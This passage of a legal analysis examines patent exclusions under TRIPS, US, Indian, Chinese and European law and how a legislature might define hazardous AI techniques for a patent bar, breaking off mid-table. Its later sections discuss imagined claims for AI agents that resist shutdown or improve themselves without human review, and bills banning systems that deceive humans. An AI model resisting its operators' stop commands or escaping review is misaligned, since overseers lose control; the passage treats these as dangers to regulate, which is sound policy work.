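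The panel rejected this in 2019. A government may judge what is necessary, but a panel decides whether the action falls into one of the three groups. The government must also identify its security interests in good faith, and the measure must be a plausible way to protect them. Russia still won, because its conflict with Ukraine since 2014 was plainly an emergency and the panel did not find the transit restrictions too remote from it.

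*Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property Rights* (2020) applied the same approach to TRIPS. After cutting relations with Qatar in 2017, Saudi Arabia took steps that kept the Qatari broadcaster beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers, and it did not prosecute beoutQ, a pirate service showing beIN's channels. The panel found that both breached TRIPS but that Article 73 excused only the first, because keeping Qataris away from Saudi lawyers was a plausible part of ending contact with Qatar. It found no such link for the failure to prosecute beoutQ, which also hurt sports organisations from countries not involved in the quarrel. Saudi Arabia appealed, and the two countries ended the dispute in 2022 without WTO members adopting the report.

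Governments therefore have to meet a standard, though a low one. The Russia panel expected a fuller explanation the further a security claim was from armed conflict. In December 2022, other panels rejected the United States' security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs, finding no emergency in international relations. The United States refused to accept that the WTO could review the question at all.

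### The American bar

Any explanation of section 151 that the United States has given to other WTO members is hard to find. If one exists, it may be in the written answers that governments exchanged when they reviewed each other's patent laws in 1997. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, publishes the text of the bar, but no member seems to have brought a case against it. In 2001 Brazil did challenge parts of US patent law, including rules on federally funded inventions, but the dispute never reached a panel.

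The United States would probably rely on Article 73, because it holds that each country judges its own security. Section 151(a) fits the clause on fissionable materials well, because most of what it excludes would use plutonium or enriched uranium. The hydrogen fuel in a fusion weapon is not fissionable, but the clause on arms should cover a part for such a weapon. Under the Russia ruling, the government mostly judges for itself whether the bar is necessary, and it is at least plausible that private patents could make weapons work slower or more expensive. A critic could still object that the government hardly needs the bar, because it may already use any patented invention if it pays compensation.

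Article 27.2 offers a second defence. Section 92 of the Atomic Energy Act already bans private atomic weapons, and the danger to life is a good reason for the ban. But the government pays contractors to make warheads, and if a panel regarded this as commercial exploitation, the United States would have trouble arguing that preventing it was necessary.

### India and China

India's bar was much wider. According to Conventus Law, a legal publisher, section 20 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1962 ruled out patents on inventions related to atomic energy, from prospecting and mining to its use and disposal. Intepat's *Nuclear Patents India* (2026) describes the matching section of the Patents Act as an absolute bar that applied regardless of an invention's purpose. That is difficult to defend under Article 27.2, because India was selling nuclear electricity and could not claim that preventing such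 activity was necessary. The clause on fissionable materials would cover much of the bar, but India would still have had to explain how an invention such as a better mining drill affected its essential security.

The United States brought a WTO complaint against India in 1996 over patents on medicines and farm chemicals, but did not challenge India's bar on atomic energy patents. This is weak evidence that the bar was lawful, because India still had years to make much of its patent law comply with WTO rules.

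In December 2025 India passed the SHANTI Act, which opens parts of its nuclear industry to private companies. According to the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, section 38 allows patents for "the peaceful uses of nuclear energy and radiation". It still excludes inventions related to activities reserved for the government and inventions that the government considers sensitive or important to national security.

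The change may not have taken effect. Conventus Law says the Act came into force on 21 December 2025, but Intepat wrote in April 2026 that its provisions would start only when the government issued a separate notification. World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules* (2026) reports the rules under the Act were still in draft in August.

The new exclusion is much easier to defend than the old one because it resembles Article 73. But the exclusion depends on the government's opinion, which a WTO panel would not simply accept. If officials refused a patent on a hospital radiation machine as "sensitive", India would have to connect the machine to fissionable materials, arms or an emergency. *'Peace' on the Nuclear Front*, a commentary on the Indian patent law blog SpicyIP, predicts "a confused ride" and questions whether the government can run the system.

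China does not grant patents on methods of nuclear transformation (splitting or fusing atomic nuclei) or on the substances they produce. Until an amendment in 2020, the statute named only the substances. According to the patent office's guidelines, these inventions matter too much to defence, the economy and public life for anyone to monopolise them. The guidelines still allow patents on the equipment, which may include reactors.

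China's stated reason is close to the American aim of limiting private control, which TRIPS does not recognise by itself as a ground for exclusion. The clause on fissionable materials can support excluding fission methods. It gives much less support for excluding fusion power or a medical isotope made in a particle accelerator, because neither needs fissionable material. Article 27.2 doesn't fit these two cases either, because both have peaceful uses that China does not want to prevent.

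### Testing an AI exclusion

An AI exclusion is strongest when a legislature bans AI models built to design biological weapons and refuses patents on training methods useful only for making such models. The refusal breaks the first rule in Article 27.1, but Article 27.2 should excuse it, because the legislature has kept the methods off the market to protect life and would have had good reason to do so regardless of its patent law.

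Now suppose the country refuses patents on a general method that lets AI systems improve their own training. Companies use the method to build better translation and coding tools, and the legislature lets them continue under a government permit. Article 27.2 no longer covers the refusal, because the country is supervising commercial use instead of preventing it. The argument for relying on the article is even weaker if the purpose is to stop one company from controlling the method. Most dual-use inventions would raise the same problem.

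The security exceptions would not do much to justify this second exclusion. A technology can be strategically important without falling into any of the three groups in Article 73. CITP, a British research centre on trade policy, lists AI among the priority sectors in the UK's industrial strategies, but AI is not a fissionable material. The clause on arms could cover a targeting system made for an army, but applying it to a training method that armies and schools both use would be a stretch. The third group covers emergencies in international relations. A severe crisis between two countries over AI attacks might qualify, but a general fear of accidents probably would not, and a permanent bar would outlast the emergency that justified it.

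The atomic bar is a poor precedent here because the TRIPS clause on fissionable materials, which applies in peacetime and has no time limit, has no equivalent for AI. WTO members could amend TRIPS to add one, but this would take broad agreement among governments that compete over AI.

Careful drafting could reduce the risk. Canada's exception survived because it applied to every product that needed approval, although legislators had only medicines in mind. A legislature worried about AI could similarly exclude any invention, whatever the technology, whose sale it must prevent to avoid mass deaths. That would answer the objection that the law singles out one field, but each refusal of a patent would still have to satisfy Article 27.2. If the legislature also revoked existing patents, Article 32 would require it to let the owners challenge the revocation in court.

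The safest option for a dual-use technique is to copy section 151(b) by granting the patent but giving the owner no rights over the dangerous use. If that use is already illegal, the owner loses no lawful sales, so the exception should pass Article 30 but would change very little.

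## Exclusions for public order and morality

A legislature that relies on the public-order exception in TRIPS can write it into patent law either as an open standard that examiners apply to each invention or as a list of inventions that nobody may patent. Section 151 of the Atomic Energy Act is in effect a list with one item. Europe combines a standard with a list, and both have been in use long enough to compare.

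### The European standard

The European Patent Office (EPO), which is not an EU body, grants patents under the European Patent Convention. Article 53(a) of the Convention excludes inventions whose commercial exploitation would be contrary to *ordre public* or morality. A legal ban on that exploitation, even in every member country, is not enough by itself to exclude an invention.

The EPO's *Decision of Technical Board of Appeal 3.3.4 dated 21 February 1995* (1995), on a patent held by the company Plant Genetic Systems, provides the working definitions of *ordre public* and morality. *Ordre public* covers public security, people's physical safety and the environment. Morality means the standards of conduct that European culture conventionally accepts. The board also read the clause on illegality to mean that whether exploiting an invention is legal does not determine whether it is morally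 acceptable.

Examiners seldom use the standard. Under *Exceptions to patentability*, in an earlier edition of the EPO's guidelines, they should object only if the public would probably find an invention so abhorrent that a patent would be inconceivable. The guidelines give anti-personnel mines as an obvious example.

### Weighing the OncoMouse

In June 1985 Harvard University applied for a European patent on animals with an added gene that makes them likely to develop tumours, for use in cancer research. The examiners refused the application on other grounds and concluded that patent law was not suited to resolving the moral problem. In 1990 an appeal board sent the case back and told the examiners to consider that problem. The board wrote that the decision would depend mainly on weighing the animals' suffering and possible risks to the environment against the invention's usefulness to mankind.

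The EPO then granted a patent covering all non-human mammals. Animal welfare groups, a church association, political parties and others filed seventeen oppositions. The office narrowed the patent to rodents in 2003, and a second appeal board narrowed it to mice in 2004, for reasons set out in the EPO's *Decision of Technical Board of Appeal 3.3.8 dated 6 July 2004* (2006).

Many of the opponents argued that patenting animals was immoral. The board replied that this was irrelevant, because Article 53(a) concerns the exploitation of a particular invention, not the act of patenting it. So it looked at what researchers would do with the animals.

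The gene was meant to cause tumours, so the animals were certain to suffer. There was evidence of a benefit from the mice, which researchers had used to test a vaccine against mammary tumours and a treatment that delayed tumour growth. But Harvard had no evidence that cancer-prone squirrels, beavers or porcupines would add anything to cancer research. The claim to mice therefore passed, while the claim to all rodents failed because it covered suffering without a matching benefit.

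Opponents suggested that researchers could use cell cultures instead. The board accepted Harvard's answer that only a whole animal has an immune system. It considered the danger from escaped mice little more than hypothetical.

The board did less weighing than its test suggests. It first wrote that the test allowed for the degree of suffering, but when applying it, the board decided that nobody could make findings about degrees of suffering and that any suffering requires a balancing benefit. In effect, it checked that each kind of animal in the claim came with a real medical benefit, without measuring that benefit against the suffering. The case would therefore give little help to an examiner who had to weigh faster drug discovery against a higher risk of a man-made epidemic.

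Applicants sometimes lose when examiners weigh an invention's benefits against its harms. NLO, a patent law firm, describes a case in which the European Patent Office refused a patent on a medicine made from rabbit skin because it judged that the benefits did not make up for the rabbits' suffering. An appeal board agreed.

### Unproven risks in Plant Genetic Systems

The patent in the 1995 case covered crops with an added gene that protects them from a class of weedkillers. Greenpeace opposed it, arguing that the crops could become weeds, spread the gene to other plants and damage ecosystems.

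The EPO board agreed that serious harm to the environment would be a reason to refuse a patent, and that some of the hazards Greenpeace described might occur. But it required the threat to be "sufficiently substantiated" when the office made its decision, and Greenpeace's documents showed only possible hazards. Since Greenpeace had not proved any actual harm, the board did not use the balancing test. The patent lost its claims to whole plants and seeds, but only because the Convention does not allow patents on plant varieties.

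Surveys did not help the opponents in either case. Greenpeace cited one in which 82 per cent of Swedish farmers opposed genetic engineering. In the OncoMouse case, an opponent cited a 1996 poll of 16,000 Europeans, of whom 47.8 per cent thought it unacceptable to develop animals such as a cancer-prone mouse for research and 41.2 per cent thought it acceptable. The boards objected that answers depend on the wording of the question and change quickly, and that polls rarely cover the invention in dispute. The criticisms are fair, but they leave examiners to predict what the public would find abhorrent with little direct evidence of public opinion.

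Under these rulings, the EPO would probably grant patents on most hazardous AI techniques, because good evidence of harm tends to arrive after the application. That evidence may not count, since the OncoMouse board held that examiners must judge an invention as of its filing date, or the date of an earlier application it relies on, and may use later evidence only if it concerns the situation at that date. Suppose a company applies in 2026 to patent a training method that is harmless on the computers of the time, but faster computers make it dangerous by 2029. An opponent would have trouble using the events of 2029 to show that exploiting the method was already contrary to *ordre public* in 2026.

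### Inventions with a lawful and an abhorrent use

The EPO is lenient with dual-use inventions. Under *Matter contrary to "ordre public" or morality*, from its 2024 guidelines, examiners should not object to a process for opening locked safes, even though it could help a burglar as well as a locksmith. They should not object to a more precise copying machine either, even if a skilled person could see how to adapt it for forging banknotes. If an application explicitly mentions an abhorrent use, the applicant has to delete the reference.

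An EPO appeal board took a similar approach in *T 0866/01 (Euthanasia Compositions/MICHIGAN STATE UNIV.)* (2005), which concerned drugs for humanely euthanizing animals. The board found that Article 53(a) did not bar the patent. The guidelines cite the case for the rule that the mere possibility of abuse is not enough to deny a patent.

This is close to the American test in *Brueckner*, where one use outside a weapon was enough to keep the fuel pellet patentable. But section 151(b) removes the patent owner's rights over use in weapons, and Article 53(a) has no equivalent. A European patent on the safe-opening process covers the process regardless of who uses it. Deleting the reference to burglary doesn't limit the patent or make the process harder to misuse.

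### The Biotechnology Directive's list

In 1998 the EU added a list for biotechnology. Article 6 of its Biotechnology Directive repeats the general standard and then names four kinds of invention that nobody may patent:

- processes for cloning human beings
- processes for modifying the human germ line, the genetic material that people pass on to their children
- uses of human embryos for industrial or commercial purposes
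- processes for genetically modifying animals that are likely to make them suffer without substantial medical benefit to people or animals, and the animals that result

The EPO adopted the list in its own rules in 1999. In *T 1553/22* (2024), an EPO appeal board explained that examiners must refuse a listed invention without weighing its benefits, except under the item on animals, which contains its own balancing test. But the list is only illustrative, so an invention not on it can still fail the general standard.

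The University of Minnesota applied to patent pigs with human blood vessels and blood, intended as a source of tissue for transplants. Mixtures of human and animal cells are not on the list, but the application was still refused. The IPKat's *Board of Appeal finds that human/pig chimeras are a risk* (2025) explains that the claims included cases where human cells could enter a pig's brain or germ line, which the board considered an offence against human dignity. The university had called the concern speculative, but the board thought it sufficient that the claims did not exclude such an outcome. This looks like an easier standard to meet than the one the board had set for Greenpeace.

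Even a list of exclusions needs interpretation, and the item on embryos needed a lot. The Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation (WARF) applied for a patent on embryonic stem cells, which can develop into many kinds of tissue. Its claims covered the cells and did not mention destroying embryos, but in 2008 the EPO's highest board ruled against WARF because destroying embryos was the only way to obtain the human cells at the filing date. The EPO's *Chapter II*, part of its 2025 guidelines, requires examiners to consider everything the application teaches and treats the timing of the destruction as irrelevant.

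The EU's Court of Justice also interpreted the item broadly in *Brüstle v Greenpeace* (2011). Oliver Brüstle, a German neuroscientist, had patented a way of making immature nerve cells from embryonic stem cells. The court held that "human embryo" includes every fertilised human egg and unfertilised eggs that researchers have stimulated to divide. It also held that an invention is unpatentable if carrying it out requires the earlier destruction of embryos, even if the patent's claims do not mention that destruction.

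In 2014, in a case brought by the International Stem Cell Corporation, the court narrowed this definition so that it no longer covers an unfertilised egg that researchers have stimulated to divide, if the egg cannot by itself develop into a human being. The 2025 guidelines accordingly allow patents on inventions that use human embryonic stem cells if the application dates from 5 June 2003 or later and a skilled person can carry out the invention with cells from such eggs. The applicant must then delete any example that relies on excluded cells, or mark it as not part of the invention.

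The exclusion therefore shrank partly because researchers found another source of cells. A legislature that excludes AI techniques by how developers make them, for instance by naming a kind of training data, should expect its exclusion to shrink too when developers find a substitute.

### The American record

American courts once applied a moral standard to patents without instruction from Congress. In the 1817 case *Lowell v. Lewis*, Justice Joseph Story interpreted "useful" in patent law to exclude inventions that injure the well-being or morals of society. His examples included inventions for poisoning people and for assisting private assassination. Later judges used this moral utility doctrine against patents on gambling machines and products designed to deceive buyers.

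*Juicy Whip v. Orange Bang* (1999) left little of the doctrine. Juicy Whip had a patent on a drinks dispenser that mixed syrup and water at the moment of sale. A transparent bowl on the machine appeared to contain the drink but did not supply it. A trial court held the patent invalid because the bowl was meant to deceive customers. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, reversed. It reasoned that making one product look like another can be a genuine use, as with imitation leather, and that other agencies are responsible for protecting consumers from deception. The court added that Congress could still exclude such inventions, and cited section 151's bar on atomic weapons patents as an example. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, morality no longer plays a meaningful role in US patent examination.

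Congress added two specific bars in the America Invents Act of 2011. One forbids patents on any claim "directed to or encompassing a human organism". As the Mondaq article notes, this bar is narrow and leaves most biotechnology patentable, including gene editing. Unlike the Atomic Energy Act's "useful solely" bar, it applies even if the claim also covers other things. Applicants can usually avoid it by limiting the claim to non-human organisms.

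The other bar, on tax strategies, is less direct. The law treats any strategy for reducing, avoiding or deferring tax as if it were already known, so the strategy cannot make an invention new or non-obvious. A program that prepares tax returns is still patentable if its own technology is new. Critics of tax patents worried that people would need a patent owner's permission to use a lawful way of paying less tax. The bar removes that problem but, like the atomic bar, does not discourage the activity itself.

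### AI practices that the EU has banned

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI, including some forms of social scoring and building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. The Act bases these bans on values such as human dignity and equality, which also underlie Article 53(a) of the European Patent Convention. In an undated web page titled *EU AI Act*, the patent attorney firm Murgitroyd therefore expects the technology behind the banned practices to become unpatentable.

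Engel and Faber (2025) argue in *The patentability of prohibited practices in the field of AI* that the bans do not have this general effect. Under Article 53(a), illegality alone is not enough to bar a patent, and most of the bans have exceptions. For example, police may in some cases use live face recognition in public to search for a missing person, and an employer may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons. An invention with lawful, useful applications like these is not always contrary to *ordre public*.

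The ban on indiscriminate face collection has no exception of its own, so Engel and Faber rely on the Act's general exemptions for research and development. This is the weakest part of their argument. They maintain that exempt research can count as commercial exploitation in patent law, and that its value to innovation should be weighed. But a company that sells access to a face database is not doing exempt research. If the main way of making money from an invention is both illegal and contrary to human dignity, a narrow research use seems a weak reason to grant the patent.

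The AI Act also does not cover purely military systems. In their longer German article, *Die Patentfähigkeit verbotener Praktiken im KI-Bereich*, Engel and Faber give this exemption no independent weight in deciding whether an invention is contrary to *ordre public* or morality.

Engel and Faber still expect the EPO to examine each application based on the use it describes. Suppose one applicant describes software that reads emotions from faces to help doctors treat depression, and another describes the same software only for ranking employees by loyalty. The first applicant should have no trouble, but the second has described a banned use, and the examiner would have to decide whether the public would find it abhorrent. The second applicant could probably avoid the question with a disclaimer excluding the workplace, as Engel and Faber expect applicants to do.

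Some applications would fail before anyone considered morality. *Is Artificial Intelligence Patentable in Europe?* (2026) explains that AI inventions must meet the ordinary requirements, such as novelty and an inventive step. The Convention also excludes mathematical and business methods as such, so a scheme for scoring citizens' trustworthiness may contain nothing technical enough to patent.

The EPO does not seem to have decided a case on a practice banned by Article 5 of the AI Act. It is not part of the EU, so it need not follow the Act, and some of its member countries, such as Switzerland and the United Kingdom, are not subject to it. But the EPO adopted the Biotechnology Directive's list of exclusions even though the Directive did not bind it. Its member countries could do the same for banned AI practices, which would exclude them more reliably than Article 53(a) does now.

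### Whether examiners can judge morality and risk

Critics often object that patent examiners are the wrong people to apply such exclusions. Most examiners are scientists or engineers, and they usually see little beyond the application and earlier publications. Some EPO officials have shared this view. The division that first heard Greenpeace's opposition held that the EPO was not the place to debate genetic engineering, and that nobody could accurately determine the extent of the risks. It thought other bodies should assess and regulate those risks.

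On appeal, the EPO board answered that the office must apply Article 53(a) even when that is difficult. But it largely agreed about risk. Companies often patent a drug before testing it on people, so the patent office cannot know whether the drug is safe. Regulators find that out later and can ban the drug even if it has a patent. The board added that gaps in regulation do not give the EPO authority to do the regulators' work.

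On morality, the EPO board in the OncoMouse case held that officials must decide from the evidence, not their own opinions, whether exploiting the invention meets accepted standards of conduct. This makes the task more manageable, but someone has to supply the evidence. An applicant has no reason to offer evidence against its own invention, and outsiders can formally oppose a patent only after the EPO has granted it. With AI, the company that owns the patent may also hold most of the evidence about what its technique can do.

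The boards answer the objection mainly by leaving examiners little to decide. Examiners do not need much expertise in risk to reject an anti-personnel mine, but under such a narrow standard they will also grant patents on many inventions that later prove dangerous. If the legislature lists the excluded inventions, it makes the moral judgement in advance, and examiners only have to decide what the invention is and whether the wording covers it. That is closer to their ordinary work, although the embryo cases show that these questions can still take years to litigate.

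## Defining a hazardous AI technique for a patent bar

A legislature that bars patents on certain inventions has to define each one well enough for examiners to recognise it. Nobody seems to have published a proposal to refuse patents on hazardous AI techniques, let alone a definition of them. The closest equivalents are bills from 2025 and 2026 that would ban or pause certain AI systems, or have them tested.

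### Why atomic weapons were easy to define

Section 151 of the Atomic Energy Act relies on a material, a device and an end use. An atomic bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and a laboratory can measure whether uranium is enriched. An engineer can recognise the device in a drawing. Its end use is a nuclear explosion, which hardly anyone wants for peaceful purposes. There are borderline cases, such as the fuel pellet in *In re Brueckner*, but few have reached a court.

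AI has no good equivalent of the special nuclear material or the atomic weapon that the Act uses to define its patent bar. The nearest thing to the material is the advanced computer chip, but the same chips train weather models and chatbots. The nearest thing to the weapon is a trained model, which is a file of numbers, and nobody can reliably tell from the numbers what the model can do. The same model may also be used to translate a letter or to help rob a bank. A training technique is further removed from the harm than the model it produces. Harmless models may be trained with the same technique as dangerous ones, much as many harmless factories use the vacuum pumps that an enrichment plant needs.

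An AI version of section 151 would therefore have to create its own equivalent of the bomb. It might read:

> No patent shall be granted for an invention useful solely in developing or operating a prohibited AI system. A patent on any other invention gives no rights over its use for that purpose. A prohibited AI system is one designed to kill large numbers of people or to prevent its authorised operators from stopping it.

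The word "designed" excludes a general chatbot that a criminal later misuses, and "authorised" excludes a system that only resists thieves and hackers. The legislature would have to ban the systems the definition covers in a separate law, since refusing a patent doesn't stop anyone from building or using them. The ban would also help justify the refusal under world trade law.

### Five invented claims

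The following inventions are imaginary, and each description gives only what the invention does:

- **Cheaper training:** a method that trains a model to the same standard with a tenth of the computation.
- **Automated AI research:** a system that proposes changes to an AI model, tests them and keeps the ones that work, with no researcher approving each step.
- **Shutdown resistance:** a method that keeps an AI agent working after someone tells it to stop.
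- **Vulnerability finding:** a system that examines software and reports flaws an attacker could exploit.
- **Safety test:** a method that gets a model to show harmful behaviour, so that its developer can measure and correct it.

A legislature worried about losing control of AI would probably want the bar to cover techniques for automating research and resisting shutdown, but it should exempt safety tests. Reasonable people could disagree about techniques for making training cheaper or finding vulnerabilities, since both are valuable and both could make a disaster more likely.

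### Sole use

The draft above covers almost none of these, because they have uses outside prohibited systems. Cheaper training is useful for every kind of model, automated research can improve a system for reading X-rays, banks want to find flaws in their own software, and safety tests can be run on permitted systems.

The draft was written to cover shutdown resistance, but that invention would probably escape it too. An applicant whose method makes an agent ignore every stop command could describe it as a way to keep a rescue robot running when a hacker sends a false command. Under *Brueckner*, one use outside a weapon was enough to avoid the atomic bar, and on the same reading the rescue robot would be enough to avoid this one. The draft would apply only if the applicant limited the claim to commands from authorised operators, which no competent patent lawyer would do.

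Lawyers kept some bomb parts outside section 151 by describing them as general-purpose switches. The bar still covers inventions such as a new arrangement of plutonium inside a warhead, which is hard to describe as anything but part of a weapon. It isn't clear that any AI techniques are so specific to weapons. A method that only helps a model design deadlier viruses would qualify, but most methods that predict how a virus behaves would also interest vaccine makers.

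### Principal purpose

Congress could replace "useful solely" with a test of the invention's principal purpose, which the USPTO wrongly read into section 151. The bar would then cover shutdown resistance if most people who wanted it meant to defy the operators. It would rightly leave out the safety test, but it would also leave out cheaper training, whose purpose is to save money. It would not cover automated research unless Congress added unsupervised self-improvement to its list of prohibited systems.

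An invention's principal purpose can be hard to determine. An examiner usually sees an application before anyone has sold the product, so the main evidence is the applicant's description. Even good sales figures might not show its purpose. Suppose 95 security firms and five criminal gangs use the same vulnerability finder. Its purpose is defence if judged by number of users, but if the gangs use it to shut down hospitals, its most important effect may be the attacks. A legislature would have to say whether examiners should count users, hours of use or damage, and each measure could give a different answer.

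A purpose test also gives different results for identical software. One company could market a shutdown-resistant agent to navies that expect enemy interference, and another could sell the same code to people who don't want regulators to switch off their systems. A patent claim covers the method regardless of who sells it, so the examiner would have to make one decision for both.

### What a model can do

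The Sanders–Casar bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, defines its targets mainly by their abilities. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that it covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Sanders and Casar's earlier summary used a lower standard, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks and any system that someone could easily modify to do so.

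The bill goes further by banning systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), the bill lists six such characteristics, beginning with the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, and both reckless and intentional violations would carry criminal penalties. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

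Reason's main objection is that the bill covers AI that companies already use. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI, and both abilities are on the list. The objection is strong if the aim is to stop a future technology, but weaker if the sponsors want current systems off the market too. However, Roll Call reports that Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs.

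The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has urged Congress to create an AI agency and can see arguments for a pause. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposed the bill because its ban would be permanent and the United States would be acting alone. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that lawmakers in Britain have an aim similar to the bill's.

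A legislature could turn the bill's list into a patent bar by refusing patents on any technique that gives a system one of the listed abilities. This would cover automated research directly and vulnerability finding through the item on hacking. It would probably also cover shutdown resistance. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, gave subverting shutdown commands as an example of the dangerous abilities the sponsors had in mind.

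Whether a method for cheaper training is hazardous depends on the model it is used to train. The same method might produce a better spam filter when used on a small model and a system that automates AI research when used on a very large one. A patent claim on the method would normally cover both uses. If the bar also copied the phrase "could lead to", it would probably cover this method and most other improvements in training, because almost any of them could contribute to a more capable system.

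Safety tests are also hard to classify. A test that only asks a model difficult questions reveals an ability without adding one, so the bar should not apply. But some tests retrain a copy of the model to see how badly it could behave, and that copy may gain the ability. The bill's ban on possessing such a system might stop researchers from keeping the copy they need to study. A patent bar based on the list would need an explicit exception for safety work.

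### Restricting self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means AI that designs better AI, which in turn designs better AI. *Reason* notes that the Sanders–Casar bill uses the term once without defining it. In November 2026 Casar called for a "skinny bill" to ban it, which might attract Republican support. When asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the broader bill.

Representative Ro Khanna of California has outlined a narrower rule. His planned Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit recursive self-improvement, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). It would also forbid models that, without human involvement, rewrite their main goals or the controls that contain them or switch them off. The ban would end once federal safeguards existed and an agency had approved the activity. These details come from a summary Khanna gave to CNBC.

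Khanna's approach works fairly well on the test claims. It would cover shutdown resistance if an agent changed its own controls, but perhaps not if an engineer installed the feature. It would cover automated research as described above, because no researcher approves each step, but not if the applicant added human approval. That distinction is still weak, because a researcher could approve 400 changes an hour without reading them, which would make the approval only nominal.

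There is also no clear point at which ordinary research becomes self-improvement. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes AI research as an especially consequential field for AI to speed up. AI is already speeding it up. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up came from using AI in research. A patent bar on self-improvement would need to specify how much of the research AI must do before the bar applies. Otherwise it might cover a program that helps an engineer correct a line of code.

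### How much computation training took

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause work on "advanced" systems, which its summary defines as those trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations or more, according to Stan's report on the bill. A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>, according to Congress Docket, a website that summarises legislation. A compute threshold is much easier to check than a purpose, because the developer knows roughly how many chips it used and for how long.

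But the threshold is defined for models, not for the techniques that patents cover. A bar limited to claims that require a training run above the threshold would miss all five test claims, because none mentions the size of the model. An applicant whose claim did mention it could delete the reference. A bar on any technique usable with a model above the threshold would catch all five, along with most of the software that AI companies write.

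Training methods that need less computation create a further problem. Suppose a dangerous model needs 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, five times the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. A method ten times as efficient would let a developer train an equally capable model with 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, half the threshold. The invention would thus spread the danger by making such models easier to train, while also moving them outside the definition. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research nonprofit Forethought, considers how far such gains could go. It describes rapid progress through better training methods, data and software alone, which the speed of building new chips would not limit.

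Proposals for an international treaty have run into the same difficulty. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement that limits the computation used in training. It also restricts research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. A method for training powerful models on a few ordinary computers would do both, so the draft is one of the few that would plainly cover training methods that need less computation. But its definition of forbidden research depends on where the research might lead, which a patent examiner would find very difficult to judge from an application.

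### Measuring prediction instead

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a measure that would be harder to evade through cheaper training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers could then use perplexity in shared safety standards.

Most language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next piece of a text. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that a model gave to the piece that actually came next, then over *N* pieces:

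- loss = −(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p<sub>i</sub>*
- perplexity = *e*<sup>loss</sup>

A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4 and a loss of about 1.39. If the probability rises to one third, perplexity falls to 3 and loss to about 1.10. Lower numbers are better, so a limit would stop developers from going below a certain figure. Under the proposal described in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

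Such a limit would still apply to a model trained by the more efficient method, because it depends on how well the model predicts, not on how much compute its training used. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who made a similar point. They were unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

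Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected to a limit based on loss. He argued that it misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he notes does not affect pretraining loss at all. In this later stage of training, a model learns from rewards to write code, solve problems and behave as an assistant.

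Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives some idea of how much a loss limit would miss. He examined downloadable reasoning models using an index that combines scores from many tests. Among models with the same perplexity, scores still rose about 52 per cent as fast as for the best downloadable models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same holds for the leading companies' private models, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure it does, and companies might also put more effort into the later stages once a cap blocked the first.

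Kaplan's first objection matters most for a patent bar. Shutdown resistance, vulnerability finding and the safety test could all work on a finished model without changing its pretraining loss, so a definition based on perplexity would have nothing to measure in those claims. Perplexity, like compute, is also a property of a particular model. An examiner reading about a training method can't know how well a future model trained with it will predict text.

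### A list kept by an agency

In the remaining option, the legislature states the general danger and an agency lists the techniques. The list could include "methods that let an AI agent override a stop command from its authorised operator" and "systems that redesign AI models without meaningful human review", with an exception for safety testing. It would bar the claims on shutdown resistance and automated research but not the other three.

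An agency that keeps a list can distinguish between techniques that a formula would group together. For example, it could list a tool that breaks into power stations by itself but leave out vulnerability finding in general. It could also consider evidence that no single applicant has, such as accident reports and tests of current models. However, a list covers only what somebody has already thought of. An inventor with a new hazardous technique would normally be ahead of the agency, because a patent application is supposed to describe something new.

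The wording would still need judgement. The item on stop commands covers a method that ignores all commands, because such a method also ignores authorised ones. This closes the rescue-robot loophole, but it means the item also covers the rescue robot itself. The agency would have to decide whether to accept this or require designers to let authorised commands through.

The table shows how each definition treats the five claims. The compute results assume that a claim must require a training run above the threshold to be covered, and the agency-list results use the two items just described.

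| Claim | Sole use | Principal purpose | Model capability | Training compute | Agency list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper training | Misses | Misses | Depends on the model | Misses | Misses |
| Automated AI research | Misses | Misses | Catches | Misses | Catches |
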